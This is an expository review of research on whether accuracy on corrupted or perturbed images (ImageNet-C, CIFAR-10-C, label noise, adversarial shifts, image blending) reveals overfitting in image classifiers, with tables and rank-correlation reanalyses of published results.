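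Two other designs, Multigrid networks and MSDNets, process a picture at several scales at once. Both have a clean error of 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, but their mCEs are better, at 73.3 and 73.6. The Multigrid network was noticeably better than the MSDNet on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that processing broad structure alongside fine detail helps a network suppress noise in individual pixels.

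Some of these differences could be due to chance, because training the same design twice does not give the same network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 points on images with the strongest pixelation, where accuracy averaged 19.7%.

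A gap of a few points between two networks on one corruption type may be due to chance. mCE, which averages over the types, varies much less. If pixelation accuracy moved by 2.4 points at every severity, mCE would change by only about 0.2. The study also found little correlation between the types it compared, so chance differences should partly cancel out. Such variation is unlikely to explain the 3.3-point gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, let alone the 8.5-point gap between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50.

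### Are smaller networks more robust?

One of the paper's experiments is closely related to overfitting. Simpler models often generalise better, all else being equal, and people often consider a network simpler if it has fewer weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore tested whether smaller networks are also more robust to corruption.

They used CondenseNets, which *CondenseNet* (2017) introduced as a compact variant of DenseNet. Training gradually removes, or prunes, the least useful weights from some layers. The milder version loses 75% of the weights in those layers and has 4.8 million weights in total. The heavier version loses 87.5% and has 2.9 million.

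The less heavily pruned CondenseNet had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8. The more heavily pruned one was worse on both, at 28.9% and 84.6. The authors conclude that small size does not improve robustness, and that CondenseNets are slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy.

The results support the conclusion that small size didn't help, but the comparison with larger networks depends on which ones are chosen. DenseNet-121 has an mCE of 73.4, far better than the more lightly pruned CondenseNet at a similar clean error. VGG-19 with batch normalisation is much larger than both, but its mCE of 81.6 is slightly worse than that CondenseNet's. The heavily pruned CondenseNet almost ties with ResNet-18, which has an mCE of 84.7 and a somewhat higher clean error.

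Later studies of pruning and other forms of compression also have conflicting results. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruned networks lost substantially more accuracy than unpruned ones on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, 31 of the 45 compressed networks that Da Silva and colleagues tested had an mCE no worse than the original's.

Compression may not explain the CIFAR-10-C result, because many of the methods involved further training and, at the extremes, mCE largely tracked clean accuracy. The compressed ResNet-50 with the best mCE had a clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 88% for the original. The ResNet-50 with the worst mCE, 201.7, had a clean accuracy of only 62.9%.

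The CondenseNet experiment can't show whether overfitting harms corruption accuracy either, because Hendrycks and Dietterich did not report training accuracy. Network size is a poor substitute, because in Rohlfs's measurements the compact MobileNet v3 large has a wider generalisation gap than the much larger VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

### Why neither score measures the generalisation gap

Both scores use only held-out images, so two networks that differ only in training accuracy, like the invented Networks A and B, get identical scores.

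Relative mCE is easier to mistake for a measure of overfitting, because it is based on a fall in accuracy. But the fall is from clean to corrupted held-out images. For each type, the formula is equivalent to:

relative corruption error on c = the network's corruption drop on c / AlexNet's corruption drop on c

VGG-19 with batch normalisation shows how different the two gaps can be in a real network. Its corruption accuracy, worked out from the 2019 scores, is about 35.5%. The clean accuracy that Rohlfs measured for it matches the clean error in the 2019 paper, so the two sets of figures can be combined. The network's three gaps on ImageNet are:

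- generalisation gap: 84.7 − 74.2 = 10.5 points
- corruption drop: 74.2 − 35.5 = 38.7 points
- train-to-corrupted gap: 84.7 − 35.5 = 49.2 points

The corruption drop is almost four times the generalisation gap.

Relative mCE can get worse when a network overfits less, so a high value is not a reliable sign of overfitting. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus clean accuracy, while the corruption drop is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy. Suppose a network has a training accuracy of 90%, a clean accuracy of 70% and a corruption accuracy of 40%. If a better training method raises only the clean accuracy, to 75%, the generalisation gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The corruption drop grows from 30 points to 35, so relative mCE will usually get worse.

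mCE does not have this particular problem, because it ignores clean accuracy.

### A measure of progress in representation learning

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that corruption robustness may be a better measure of future progress in representation learning than clean error. A representation is the features that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label, such as edges, textures and shapes. Designers of DenseNets and ResNeXts had argued that their networks learned better representations. Their main evidence was a small reduction in clean error, but the differences in mCE were much larger.

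Some researchers have since reported both mCE and relative mCE, as *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) does when it evaluates a method for learning representations.

The suggestion is reasonable, since features that survive noise and blur are more useful than features that do not. However, the 2019 paper has no independent measure of representation quality, so it cannot confirm that mCE tracks it. Networks with different mCEs can also score almost the same on the companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. On its measure of how much a network's five most likely labels change between slightly different frames, VGG-19 scores 78.6 and ResNet-50 scores 78.3, although their mCEs are 12 points apart.

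Even if mCE measures representations well, it may not detect overfitting. Held-out images are enough to compare which network has learned more useful features, but detecting overfitting also requires the training images. A network with better features may label both training and held-out images more accurately, so its mCE can improve while its generalisation gap stays the same or grows.

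## Can corruption accuracy separate overfitted networks from well-fitted ones?

To test whether corruptions reveal overfitting, researchers need networks whose generalisation gaps they already know. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained 16 networks on CIFAR-10 and deliberately overfitted some of them. They then altered the training data in six ways, including with Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, and compared how quickly the networks lost accuracy.

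### Sixteen networks with known gaps

Eight of the networks are VGGs, which pass an image through a plain stack of layers. The other eight are ResNets, which have shortcuts that let information skip layers. Within each design, the networks C1 to C8 cover every combination of three choices:

- **Regularisation**, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. The regularised networks had a penalty on large weights, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network) and data augmentation with shifted and mirrored images. The VGGs also trained on slightly rotated images and had dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
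- **Size**, small or large.
- **Training images**, 45,000 or 5,000.

A separate set of 5,000 validation images gave the clean accuracy for the gaps, which are in percentage points.

| Network | Regularised | Size | Training images | VGG gap | ResNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | small | 45,000 | 6.95 | 7.69 |
| C2 | no | small | 45,000 | 29.36 | 8.27 |
| C3 | yes | large | 45,000 | 10.07 | 12.08 |
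| C4 | no | large | 45,000 | 22.78 | 16.79 |
| C5 | yes | small | 5,000 | 30.71 | 48.72 |
| C6 | no | small | 5,000 | 45.62 | 44.09 |
| C7 | yes | large | 5,000 | 42.26 | 49.58 |
| C8 | no | large | 5,000 | 54.20 | 45.54 |

Training set size affected the gap most. Networks trained on 5,000 images had gaps that were wider by an average of 26 points for VGGs and 36 points for ResNets. Large networks had gaps about 4 points wider than small ones.

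Without regularisation, the VGGs' average gap was 15 points wider, while the ResNets' was about a point narrower. Pavlitskaya and colleagues rank regularisation as the second most important factor, but that ranking holds only for the VGGs.

### Corrupting the training images

Pavlitskaya and colleagues applied the corruptions to the networks' training images and did not retrain the networks afterwards. The experiment therefore didn't measure corruption accuracy, which is based on held-out images.

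The idea is that a network that has memorised its training pictures may stop recognising them once their pixels change.

Testing on corrupted training images makes the networks easier to compare, because they all have similar accuracy on the clean versions. Fifteen of the 16 networks label at least 97.7% of their clean training images correctly, and the other labels 91.1%. On clean held-out images, VGG C1 labels 91.7% correctly and VGG C8 labels 45.8%. C8 would almost certainly do worse on corrupted held-out images too, simply because it is less accurate, so that result would be little evidence that the corruptions themselves expose overfitting.

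The method is also useful in practice because it needs no held-out set. It does need the training images, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a network without them.

Networks with large and small generalisation gaps responded differently to the corruptions, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues judged the difference too small to separate the two groups with confidence. They also found no significant difference between corruption types, so none worked as a specialised test for overfitting.

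### Label noise

Two of the other five methods change the labels instead of the images. The first comes from Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed Model Validation*. In the version that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Replace a share r of the training labels with wrong ones.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the altered data.
3. Measure its accuracy on those same altered labels.
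4. Repeat for r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and fit a straight line to the accuracies.

The score measures how steeply accuracy falls as r, the fraction of wrong labels, rises. A network that learns only the real pattern will disagree with the wrong labels, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% as r rises from 0 to 0.5, which gives a score of 1. A network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, stays at 100% and scores 0. A low score therefore suggests overfitting, though it can also mean that a model is too simple to learn the data.

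Zhang, Barr and colleagues tested the extreme case, a decision tree that could grow without limit. Its training accuracy stayed at 100% however many labels they changed. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, a linear classifier had a slope of 0.81 and a random forest, a more complex model, had a slope of 0.10. Their test accuracies were almost the same, at 94% and 91%.

Most of these tests used small two-class problems. According to the 2019 paper, the theory behind the method does not really cover deep networks, since some of them can learn random labels.

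Pavlitskaya and colleagues added a variant called PTV. They train on the altered labels in the same way but measure accuracy on the original, correct ones. A network that has memorised the wrong labels does badly on this measure, so a steep slope suggests overfitting. PTV can work with a single noise level, which saves computing time. Both methods require retraining, so they test a network's design and training procedure more than they test a particular trained network.

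### Attacks and random noise

The remaining three methods alter the training images and leave the finished network alone:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, is an adversarial attack. It calculates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moves all the values by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. This requires access to the network's internal calculations.
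- **Spatial attacks** shift and rotate an image. The attacker tries several combinations and picks one that harms the particular network, which requires only its outputs.
- **Gaussian noise** is the same kind of noise as in ImageNet-C, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues applied it separately from the Hendrycks corruptions, at their own series of strengths.

Roman Werpachowski and colleagues had earlier used adversarial images to look for test-set overfitting. Pavlitskaya and colleagues adapted the idea to the training set.

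They first judged all six methods by looking at graphs of accuracy against strength. In their view, the two label-noise methods and the spatial attacks separated the networks best. FGSM separated the ResNets but not the VGGs, and Gaussian noise did poorly on both.

### Turning the curves into numbers

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also defined two metrics for the shape of an accuracy curve. Write A(r) for accuracy at strength r, where r = 0 means unaltered images and p is the highest strength:

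maximum decrease = largest value of | A(r) − A(r − 1) | for r = 1, …, p

squared error = sum over r = 1, …, p of [ A(r) − (A(0) + k × r) ]²

Here k is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Both metrics are based on the observation that accuracy tended to fall steadily in well-fitted networks and collapse suddenly in overfitted ones. High values of either metric therefore suggest overfitting.

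Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% as the strength rises. Its maximum decrease is 0.2 and its squared error is 0. Another network's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Its maximum decrease is 0.5 and its squared error is about 0.05, although both networks end at the same accuracy.

The 2022 paper has tables of these values but does not correlate them with the gaps. The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation between each metric and the gaps, calculated from the published figures. A value of 1 means the metric puts the eight networks in the same order as their gaps, and −1 means the reverse order.

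| Method | Metric | Sign expected if it works | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial attacks | Maximum decrease | + | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Spatial attacks | Squared error | + | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| FGSM | Maximum decrease | + | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| FGSM | Squared error | + | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian noise | Maximum decrease | + | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Gaussian noise | Squared error | + | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| Perturbed Model Validation | Slope | − | −0.38 | −0.79 |
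| PTV | Slope | + | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With only eight networks, a correlation must reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlations for spatial attacks reach this threshold for both designs.

The table has no row for the Hendrycks corruptions because Pavlitskaya and colleagues could not apply their metrics to these corruptions. Both metrics require evenly spaced strengths, and the benchmark's severity levels are unevenly spaced.

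Gaussian noise is the closest substitute, but the generalisation gap correlates negatively with maximum decrease, the largest loss of accuracy between two neighbouring noise strengths. If noise revealed overfitting, the correlations would be positive. VGG C1 has the smallest gap of the VGGs, yet it lost 53 points in one step, while VGG C7 has a gap of 42 points and never lost more than 6. The negative correlations are too weak to show that overfitting protects a network against noise, but they don't support the idea that noise reveals it.

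The label-noise results are weaker than they looked in the graphs, at least for the VGGs. The Perturbed Model Validation slopes seem to reflect regularisation more than the generalisation gap. All four regularised VGGs, even C7, have slopes close to 1, while three of the four unregularised ones have slopes close to 0. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also name C3 as one of the two best-fitted VGGs according to PTV, but in their table it has the steepest slope of the eight, which would make it the most overfitted.

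The sum of the two slopes suggests a reason. If a network still fits the correctly labelled images and gives every mislabelled one either its true label or its false one, each mislabelled image counts as an error on exactly one of the two tests. The slopes should then add up to about 1, as they do for VGGs C2, C6 and C8. For C3, C4, C5 and C7 they add up to between 2.0 and 2.3, so these networks must have lost accuracy in some other way too. Training probably went badly at the higher noise levels, in which case the slopes are weak evidence about overfitting.

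### How firm is the negative result?

Pavlitskaya and colleagues judged the corruption results by eye, without a metric or statistical test, which is an uncertain method. For FGSM, they saw a separation among the ResNets but none among the VGGs, even though the rank correlations for maximum decrease are almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.74. A similar correlation could exist for the corruptions without being obvious on a graph.

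The graph for the corruptions also colours the networks by training set size, which does not quite match their gaps. C1 to C4 are green and C5 to C8 are red. VGG C2 is green with a gap of 29.4 points, and VGG C5 is red with a gap of 30.7. Even a perfect test for overfitting would place these two side by side, which would make the colour groups look poorly separated.

This objection does not apply to the ResNets. The green ResNets all have gaps of 16.8 points or less, while the red ones all have gaps of 44 or more. A useful test should have separated the two groups easily, so the weak separation here is stronger evidence against using corruptions to detect overfitting.

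Another difficulty is that regularisation combined several changes, including data augmentation, which can affect robustness directly. The regularised and unregularised networks also differed in batch size, learning rate and the scale of their pixel values. If two networks respond differently to a corruption, the experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible.

Augmentation is a particular concern for the spatial attacks, since the regularised networks were trained on shifted images. Among networks with the same regularisation, however, the rank correlation between gap and maximum decrease is 0.8 in all four groups (regularised and unregularised VGGs, regularised and unregularised ResNets). So augmentation does not explain the link, although each group has only four networks.

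Among networks trained on the same number of images, the correlation is still 0.8 in both groups of VGGs, but only 0.4 for the ResNets with 45,000 images and −0.4 for those with 5,000. The spatial attacks can thus distinguish ResNets trained on little data from those trained on plenty, but there is no good evidence that they can rank ResNets more finely. The generalisation gaps of the four ResNets with 5,000 images differ by only 5.5 points, so there was little difference to detect.

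Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried their metrics on two networks outside the pool, LeNet and MobileNet, training each on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits. LeNet's gap was 43 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on MNIST. PTV distinguished the two cases clearly, with slopes of 1.02 and 0.03. Under the spatial attacks, LeNet's maximum decrease was 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on MNIST, so the MNIST version looked slightly more overfitted even though it had almost no gap.

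The 2022 paper presents comparison across datasets as one advantage of its metrics. The LeNet result is evidence against this for spatial attacks, perhaps because shifting and rotating digits is a different task from shifting and rotating photographs.

### Eleven networks with published accuracies

A second group of networks comes from *Quantifying Overfitting* (Rezaei and Sabokrou, 2023). It consists of 11 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for different lengths of time, with and without data augmentation and dropout. The paper gives each network's training accuracy, clean accuracy and average accuracy on altered test images, which allows a direct calculation on held-out images.

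They use their own alterations rather than those of CIFAR-10-C. They list Gaussian blur, rotation, a change of perspective, and changes to sharpness, brightness and hue. Only the blur and the brightness change resemble the benchmark's corruptions, and none of the listed alterations adds noise.

| Network | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Generalisation gap | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
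| 1 | 99.99% | 94.78% | 5.21 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 84.04% | 15.96 | 35.7% |
| 3 | 97.73% | 92.42% | 5.31 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 97.69% | 90.06% | 7.63 | 46.4% |
| 5 | 95.75% | 90.02% | 5.73 | 45.6% |
| 6 | 95.66% | 88.67% | 6.99 | 46.7% |
| 7 | 91.68% | 88.87% | 2.81 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 86.31% | 84.24% | 2.07 | 40.3% |
| 9 | 82.77% | 82.52% | 0.25 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 82.52% | 80.31% | 2.21 | 41.8% |
| 11 | 79.77% | 79.52% | 0.25 | 45.1% |

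Across the networks in the table, accuracy on corrupted images has a rank correlation of 0.16 with the generalisation gap. This is weak and positive, whereas it would be strongly negative if low accuracy on corrupted images were a sign of overfitting. The correlation with clean accuracy is 0.76. Accuracy on corrupted images is therefore some guide to how good these networks are in general, but almost no help in identifying which of them have overfitted.

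Network 2 is the only one with a gap above 8 points, and it has the lowest accuracy on altered images. Without it, the correlation between the gap and accuracy on altered images rises to 0.55. The remaining networks with wider gaps tend to do better on altered images because they also tend to have higher clean accuracy. For example, Network 1 has a wider gap than Network 11 but is 10 points more accurate on altered images.

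Corruption accuracy does somewhat better at separating networks with similar clean accuracy. Networks 2 and 8 both label about 84% of clean test images correctly, but their generalisation gaps are 16 and 2 points. Network 2, the overfitted one, is 4.7 points less accurate on corrupted images. Two other pairs are as closely matched in clean accuracy. Network 6 has a gap 4.2 points wider than Network 7's and is 0.8 points less accurate on corrupted images. Network 4 has a gap 1.9 points wider than Network 5's but is 0.9 points more accurate on corrupted images.

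Corruption accuracy may therefore reveal severe overfitting when clean accuracy is held constant, but the evidence is essentially one pair of networks. A ResNet-18 that fits its training images perfectly but reaches only 84% on new ones was also probably trained without augmentation, and that alone, rather than overfitting, could have made it less robust.

The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images tracks the generalisation gap better than accuracy on corrupted images does. Its rank correlation with the gap is 0.67, which is statistically significant for 11 networks, but the drop is still far from a reliable guide. Network 8 has the third-largest drop, at 43.9 points, although its gap is only 2.1 points.

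Rezaei and Sabokrou wanted to detect overfitting when someone downloads a network without knowing its training accuracy and has only a few test images. Their method uses the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. They measure the angle between this list and the weights for the correct class, and the angle between the list and the directions that have no effect on the scores of the other classes. The sum of the two angles is their overfitting score, and they did not intend the altered images as a separate test for overfitting.

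The score does not solve the problem either. Rezaei and Sabokrou report that it increases with overfitting, but its rank correlation with the gap in their main table is only 0.17. A second score, which combines rescaled versions of the same angles, has a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on the altered images. They note that a less overfitted network does not necessarily cope better with such changes.

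None of the seven networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, has a gap above 2 points, so there were no overfitted networks to detect.

### Longer training, less data and wrong labels

Few other experiments deliberately overfit networks and then test them on corrupted images. Those experiments use CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, so they don't answer the question for ImageNet-C.

Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, trained ResNet-18s on 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10. Some runs lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Two lasted 1,000, which Hedges describes as extreme overfitting. One of these two used ordinary training, and the other used a method that removes the part of each update that would only scale a layer's weights up or down.

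With ordinary training, clean accuracy averaged 75.2% over 20 runs of 100 epochs and was 70.5% in the single run of 1,000 epochs. The two long runs compare as follows on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training method, 1,000 epochs | Clean accuracy | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% | 67% | 59% | 51% | 59.0% |
| Modified | 65.8% | 64% | 61% | 55% | 60.4% |

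The modified network was 4.7 points less accurate on clean images than the unmodified one, but 1.4 points more accurate on corrupted ones. If both networks fitted their training images perfectly, which is likely after 1,000 epochs, the generalisation gap was 34.2 points for the modified network and 29.5 for the unmodified one. The more overfitted network would then have had the higher corruption accuracy. At severity 5, the modified network was also more accurate than all the networks trained for only 100 epochs.

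This is weak evidence against the idea that overfitting always lowers corruption accuracy. Hedges did each long training run only once and warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the results. The two networks also differed in training method, which may have affected robustness directly.

Training on wrong labels can also cause overfitting. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, trained ResNet-18s on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after changing between 10% and 90% of the labels at random. They turned off data augmentation and the penalty on large weights so that the networks could fit the wrong labels. They tested the networks on two CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, and averaged 30 runs at each level of label noise. Both corruptions lowered accuracy, Gaussian noise more than blur.

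Like Jiang and colleagues' networks, these networks fit nearly all their training labels, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish an effect of overfitting from an effect of low clean accuracy. It avoids one problem in the other studies, because none of its networks were trained with data augmentation.

Mallinar and colleagues also studied a much simpler case, where they could predict mathematically when a corruption should hurt performance. They trained linear classifiers to tell dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. Each had 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in the image, and was trained on at most 2,000 images, so it could fit every label exactly, including wrong ones.

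In their analysis, one can describe images by a set of directions in which they vary. Overall brightness is a typical direction with a lot of variation, while fine detail varies much less. Fitting wrong labels introduces errors into the classifier's weights along all these directions. A corruption multiplies the effect of the errors along direction i by

(variance of corrupted images along i) / (variance of training images along i)

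Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, which makes the ratio very large for fine detail. Blur removes fine detail, so the ratio falls below 1 and the errors matter less. Mallinar and colleagues found settings in which their linear classifiers did better on blurred images than on clean ones.

Corrupting an image can help an overfitted network if it removes misleading detail, which complicates the argument that such a network should fail on corrupted images because it depends on incidental detail. Noise and blur could then have opposite effects on the same overfitted classifier, and an average over corruption types would partly hide both effects. However, blur lowered the ResNet-18s' accuracy, as noise did, so the linear theory applies only partly to them.

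Training on less data also did not always make the linear classifiers less robust. With correct labels and 2,000 training images, their excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) was 30% on blurred images and 47% on noisy ones. With 500 training images, it was 25% and 31%. A linear classifier of this kind is most unstable when the number of training images is close to the number of weights, so adding images can make it worse at first. By contrast, more data always narrowed the gap on clean images for Pavlitskaya and colleagues' networks.

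*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) also varied the amount of data, from 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. But all of these networks were trained on adversarial images to make them more robust, so we can infer little from them about ordinary overfitted networks.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) varied regularisation, training time and the number of training images, all of which affect overfitting. When the researchers plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of similar images, the networks stayed close to a single straight line (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). They found the same pattern with the fog corruption from CIFAR-10-C.

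If that pattern holds generally, two networks with the same clean accuracy should do about equally well on foggy images, even if one fits its training images much better. Rezaei and Sabokrou's Networks 2 and 8 differ by more than this suggests, but their test images had no fog, and fog is only one of the benchmark's 15 corruption types.

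## Do other ways of altering images reveal overfitting better?

Some researchers have also searched for the image change that most harms a particular network, blended training images together, or measured how strongly a network reacts to tiny changes. Several of these methods predict the generalisation gap fairly well on some groups of networks, but none does so on all of them.

### Small shifts that fool one network

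Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, looked for test-set overfitting without collecting a new test set. Their method makes a second estimate of a network's error from the same images:

1. Leave every image that the network already gets wrong as it is.
2. For every image that it gets right, try all shifts of up to five pixels in each direction.
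3. If any shift causes a mistake, replace the image with a shifted copy that does so. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the mistakes on the resulting images, each multiplied by a weight, and divide by the number of images.

The search creates extra mistakes, and the weights compensate for them:

weight of a misclassified image = 1 / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would turn into this one.

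Suppose a network mislabels image A but correctly labels B and C, two slightly shifted versions of it, and the procedure turns both B and C into A. If all three are equally likely to occur, the network's true error on them is one third. Whichever of them is in the dataset, the procedure produces A, which has n = 2 and counts as a third of a mistake, so the estimate is also one third. Now suppose the dataset contains only B, and the network labels B correctly because it was trained on it. Its ordinary error is 0, but the adversarial estimate is still one third.

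The independence test subtracts each image's ordinary error (0 or 1) from its weighted error after the procedure, then averages the results. If the network is independent of the images, the average should be close to zero. A statistical bound gives the largest average that chance could plausibly produce, and a larger average is evidence that the network depends on those images.

Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to two ImageNet networks and compared several ways of choosing the shift. The "strongest" shift causes the most confident mistake, and the "smallest" is the shortest one that causes any mistake.

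| Network | Images | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1,271,167 training images | Strongest | Dependence detected at 99.9994% confidence |
| VGG16 | The same | Smallest successful | Not detected |
| VGG16 | The same | Random | Not detected |
| VGG16 | Test set | Strongest | Not detected (p = 0.96) |
| ResNet-50, trained 120 times | Test set | Strongest | Not detected (p = 1) |

The training images served as a check on the method, since a network depends on the images it trained on. But the method detected this dependence only with a very large sample. On training samples about as large as the test set, it detected no dependence either. The last two rows are therefore weak evidence that the networks had not overfitted the test set, although Recht and colleagues reached the same conclusion with new images.

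The test also doesn't measure the size of the generalisation gap. With more images, the same difference between the two error estimates becomes more statistically significant, even though the network has not changed.

The weights are correct only if a shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. This assumption is reasonable for ImageNet photographs, which nobody centred carefully, but not for CIFAR-10, where the objects are roughly centred. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore exclude CIFAR-10, so their test can't be checked on the 16 networks with known gaps.

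The strength of the change matters too. In an experiment on artificial data with 500 features, the test reliably detected overfitting only when the change was between about 10 and 50 units. Smaller changes had almost no effect on the error estimate. Larger ones moved the data to places where real examples rarely occur, so the resulting mistakes had weights close to zero.

### A competition to predict the gap

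Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, described a contest on predicting generalisation in deep learning (PGDL). Entrants wrote a program that received a trained network and its training images, but no held-out images, and returned a number meant to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

| Tasks | Purpose | Images and network designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Development | CIFAR-10 with VGG-like networks; SVHN house numbers with Network-in-Network designs |
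| 4 and 5 | Public leaderboard | CINIC-10, an extension of CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalisation |
| 6 to 9 | Final ranking | Flowers, pets and CIFAR-10 with Network-in-Network designs; Fashion-MNIST clothing with VGG-like networks |

The eight tasks (there was no Task 3) contain 550 networks. None of the tasks uses full-size ImageNet photographs, so the results may not carry over to ImageNet-C.

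The organisers trained all the networks until they fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the gap is nearly the same as clean error. Predicting the gap without held-out images is still hard, but the contest can't show whether a method can distinguish between two networks with equal clean accuracy and different training accuracy.

The scoring works on pairs of networks. For each pair, one notes which network has the larger gap and which has the larger predicted value. The score is the mutual information between these two answers, meaning how much one reveals about the other, as a percentage of the maximum. A score of 0 means that the prediction is useless. A score of 20 corresponds to ordering roughly three pairs in four correctly, and 100 means that the prediction fully determines the order. (Mutual information ignores direction, so a method that got every pair the wrong way round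 would also score 100.)

The organisers also calculated the score within groups of networks that shared settings such as depth or learning rate, and kept the lowest result. A method that only detects a network's depth will therefore score badly, because it cannot distinguish between networks of equal depth.

### Flips, colours and edge maps

The second-placed entry resembles a corruption test. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) altered training images and penalised networks whose predictions changed. The penalty was the fall in the network's confidence if the predicted class stayed the same, or a fixed number for that alteration if the class changed.

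They gave larger penalties for mistakes on alterations that leave texture intact, because a network should handle those easily. In their best entry, the penalty was 6 points for a mistake on a mirrored image and 12 for one on a mirrored image with stronger colours. It was only 3 for an edge map, because reducing an image to its edges removes most of its texture, and 1 for a brighter image. Their list of alterations contains no noise or blur, and brightness is the only one of the 15 ImageNet-C types on it.

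This entry scored 41.8 on the public tasks but only 10.6 on the private ones. Aithal and colleagues set the penalties by experiment, so they may have tuned them to the public tasks. The winning entry averaged 23.9 on Tasks 4 and 5 and 22.9 on the final four, so the private tasks were not simply harder for everyone.

The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), considered ordinary alterations in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* but saw two problems. First, a comparison is unfair unless one knows which alterations each network was trained on. Second, an alteration may produce images unlike any the networks were trained on, and the networks may all then give more or less random answers, whatever their generalisation gaps. Both objections apply to ImageNet-C, the second most strongly at high severities.

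Their solution was to average pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, so that each blend lay between two images the network was trained on. They multiplied the error on these blends by a measure of how poorly the network's first layer separates the classes. This entry scored 44.0 on flowers and 25.9 on the final CIFAR-10 task, but 0.0 on the other CIFAR-10 task, which used VGG-like networks.

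### Perturbation response curves

Two networks can be equally accurate on half-and-half blends even though one of them started failing much earlier, on weaker blends. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, therefore measured accuracy at a whole range of strengths:

1. Take a sample of training images.
2. Pair each image x with another image x′, from either the same class or a different one.
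3. Replace x with (1 − α)x + αx′, where α is the strength of the blend and rises from 0 to 0.5.
4. Measure accuracy at each strength and plot it as a curve.
5. Reduce the curve to one number.

One can also blend hidden activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, instead of the images themselves.

The main summary is the Gi-score, which is based on the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality. It compares the network with an ideal one whose accuracy stays at 100%. For each strength, one adds up the area under the accuracy curve so far, which gives a second, rising curve. The Gi-score is the area between the ideal network's rising curve and the real one's, divided by the area under the ideal one. If the strengths are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and A(α) is accuracy at strength α, this is equivalent to:

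Gi-score = 1 − 2 × ∫ A(α) × (1 − α) dα

The factor (1 − α) gives more weight to accuracy lost at low strengths. Suppose that two networks both fall from 100% to 50% accuracy, one at a fifth of full strength and the other at half. Their Gi-scores are 0.32 and 0.125, and a higher score predicts a larger generalisation gap. A test at full strength alone would find no difference between them.

The average competition scores over the eight tasks were:

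| Method | Blending input images | Blending first-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, half-and-half only | 17.5 | 3.3 |
| Same class, whole curve | 21.4 | 8.3 |
| Different classes, whole curve | 18.5 | 11.5 |

The winning entry also averaged 21.4, but it included the extra measure of class separation. The best combination Schiff and colleagues found averaged 23.6. It merges the whole-curve score for same-class images with the half-and-half result. They chose it after the competition with all the networks available, so its small lead over the winner is weak evidence that it is better.

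Using the whole curve helped on five of the eight tasks. On both CINIC-10 tasks, the half-and-half test alone did clearly better. Blending the input images usually worked better than blending activations, except with the VGG-like networks. On Fashion-MNIST, different-class blends scored 16.2 in the first layer and 4.5 at the input.

Results also varied greatly between groups of networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, the whole-curve score for same-class images was 30.5 for Network-in-Network designs and 0.8 for VGG-like ones. The two groups also differed in data augmentation, so design may not be the only reason for the difference.

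Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, and found that it predicted the gap less well than blending did. They give no figures, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues also got poor results with noise.

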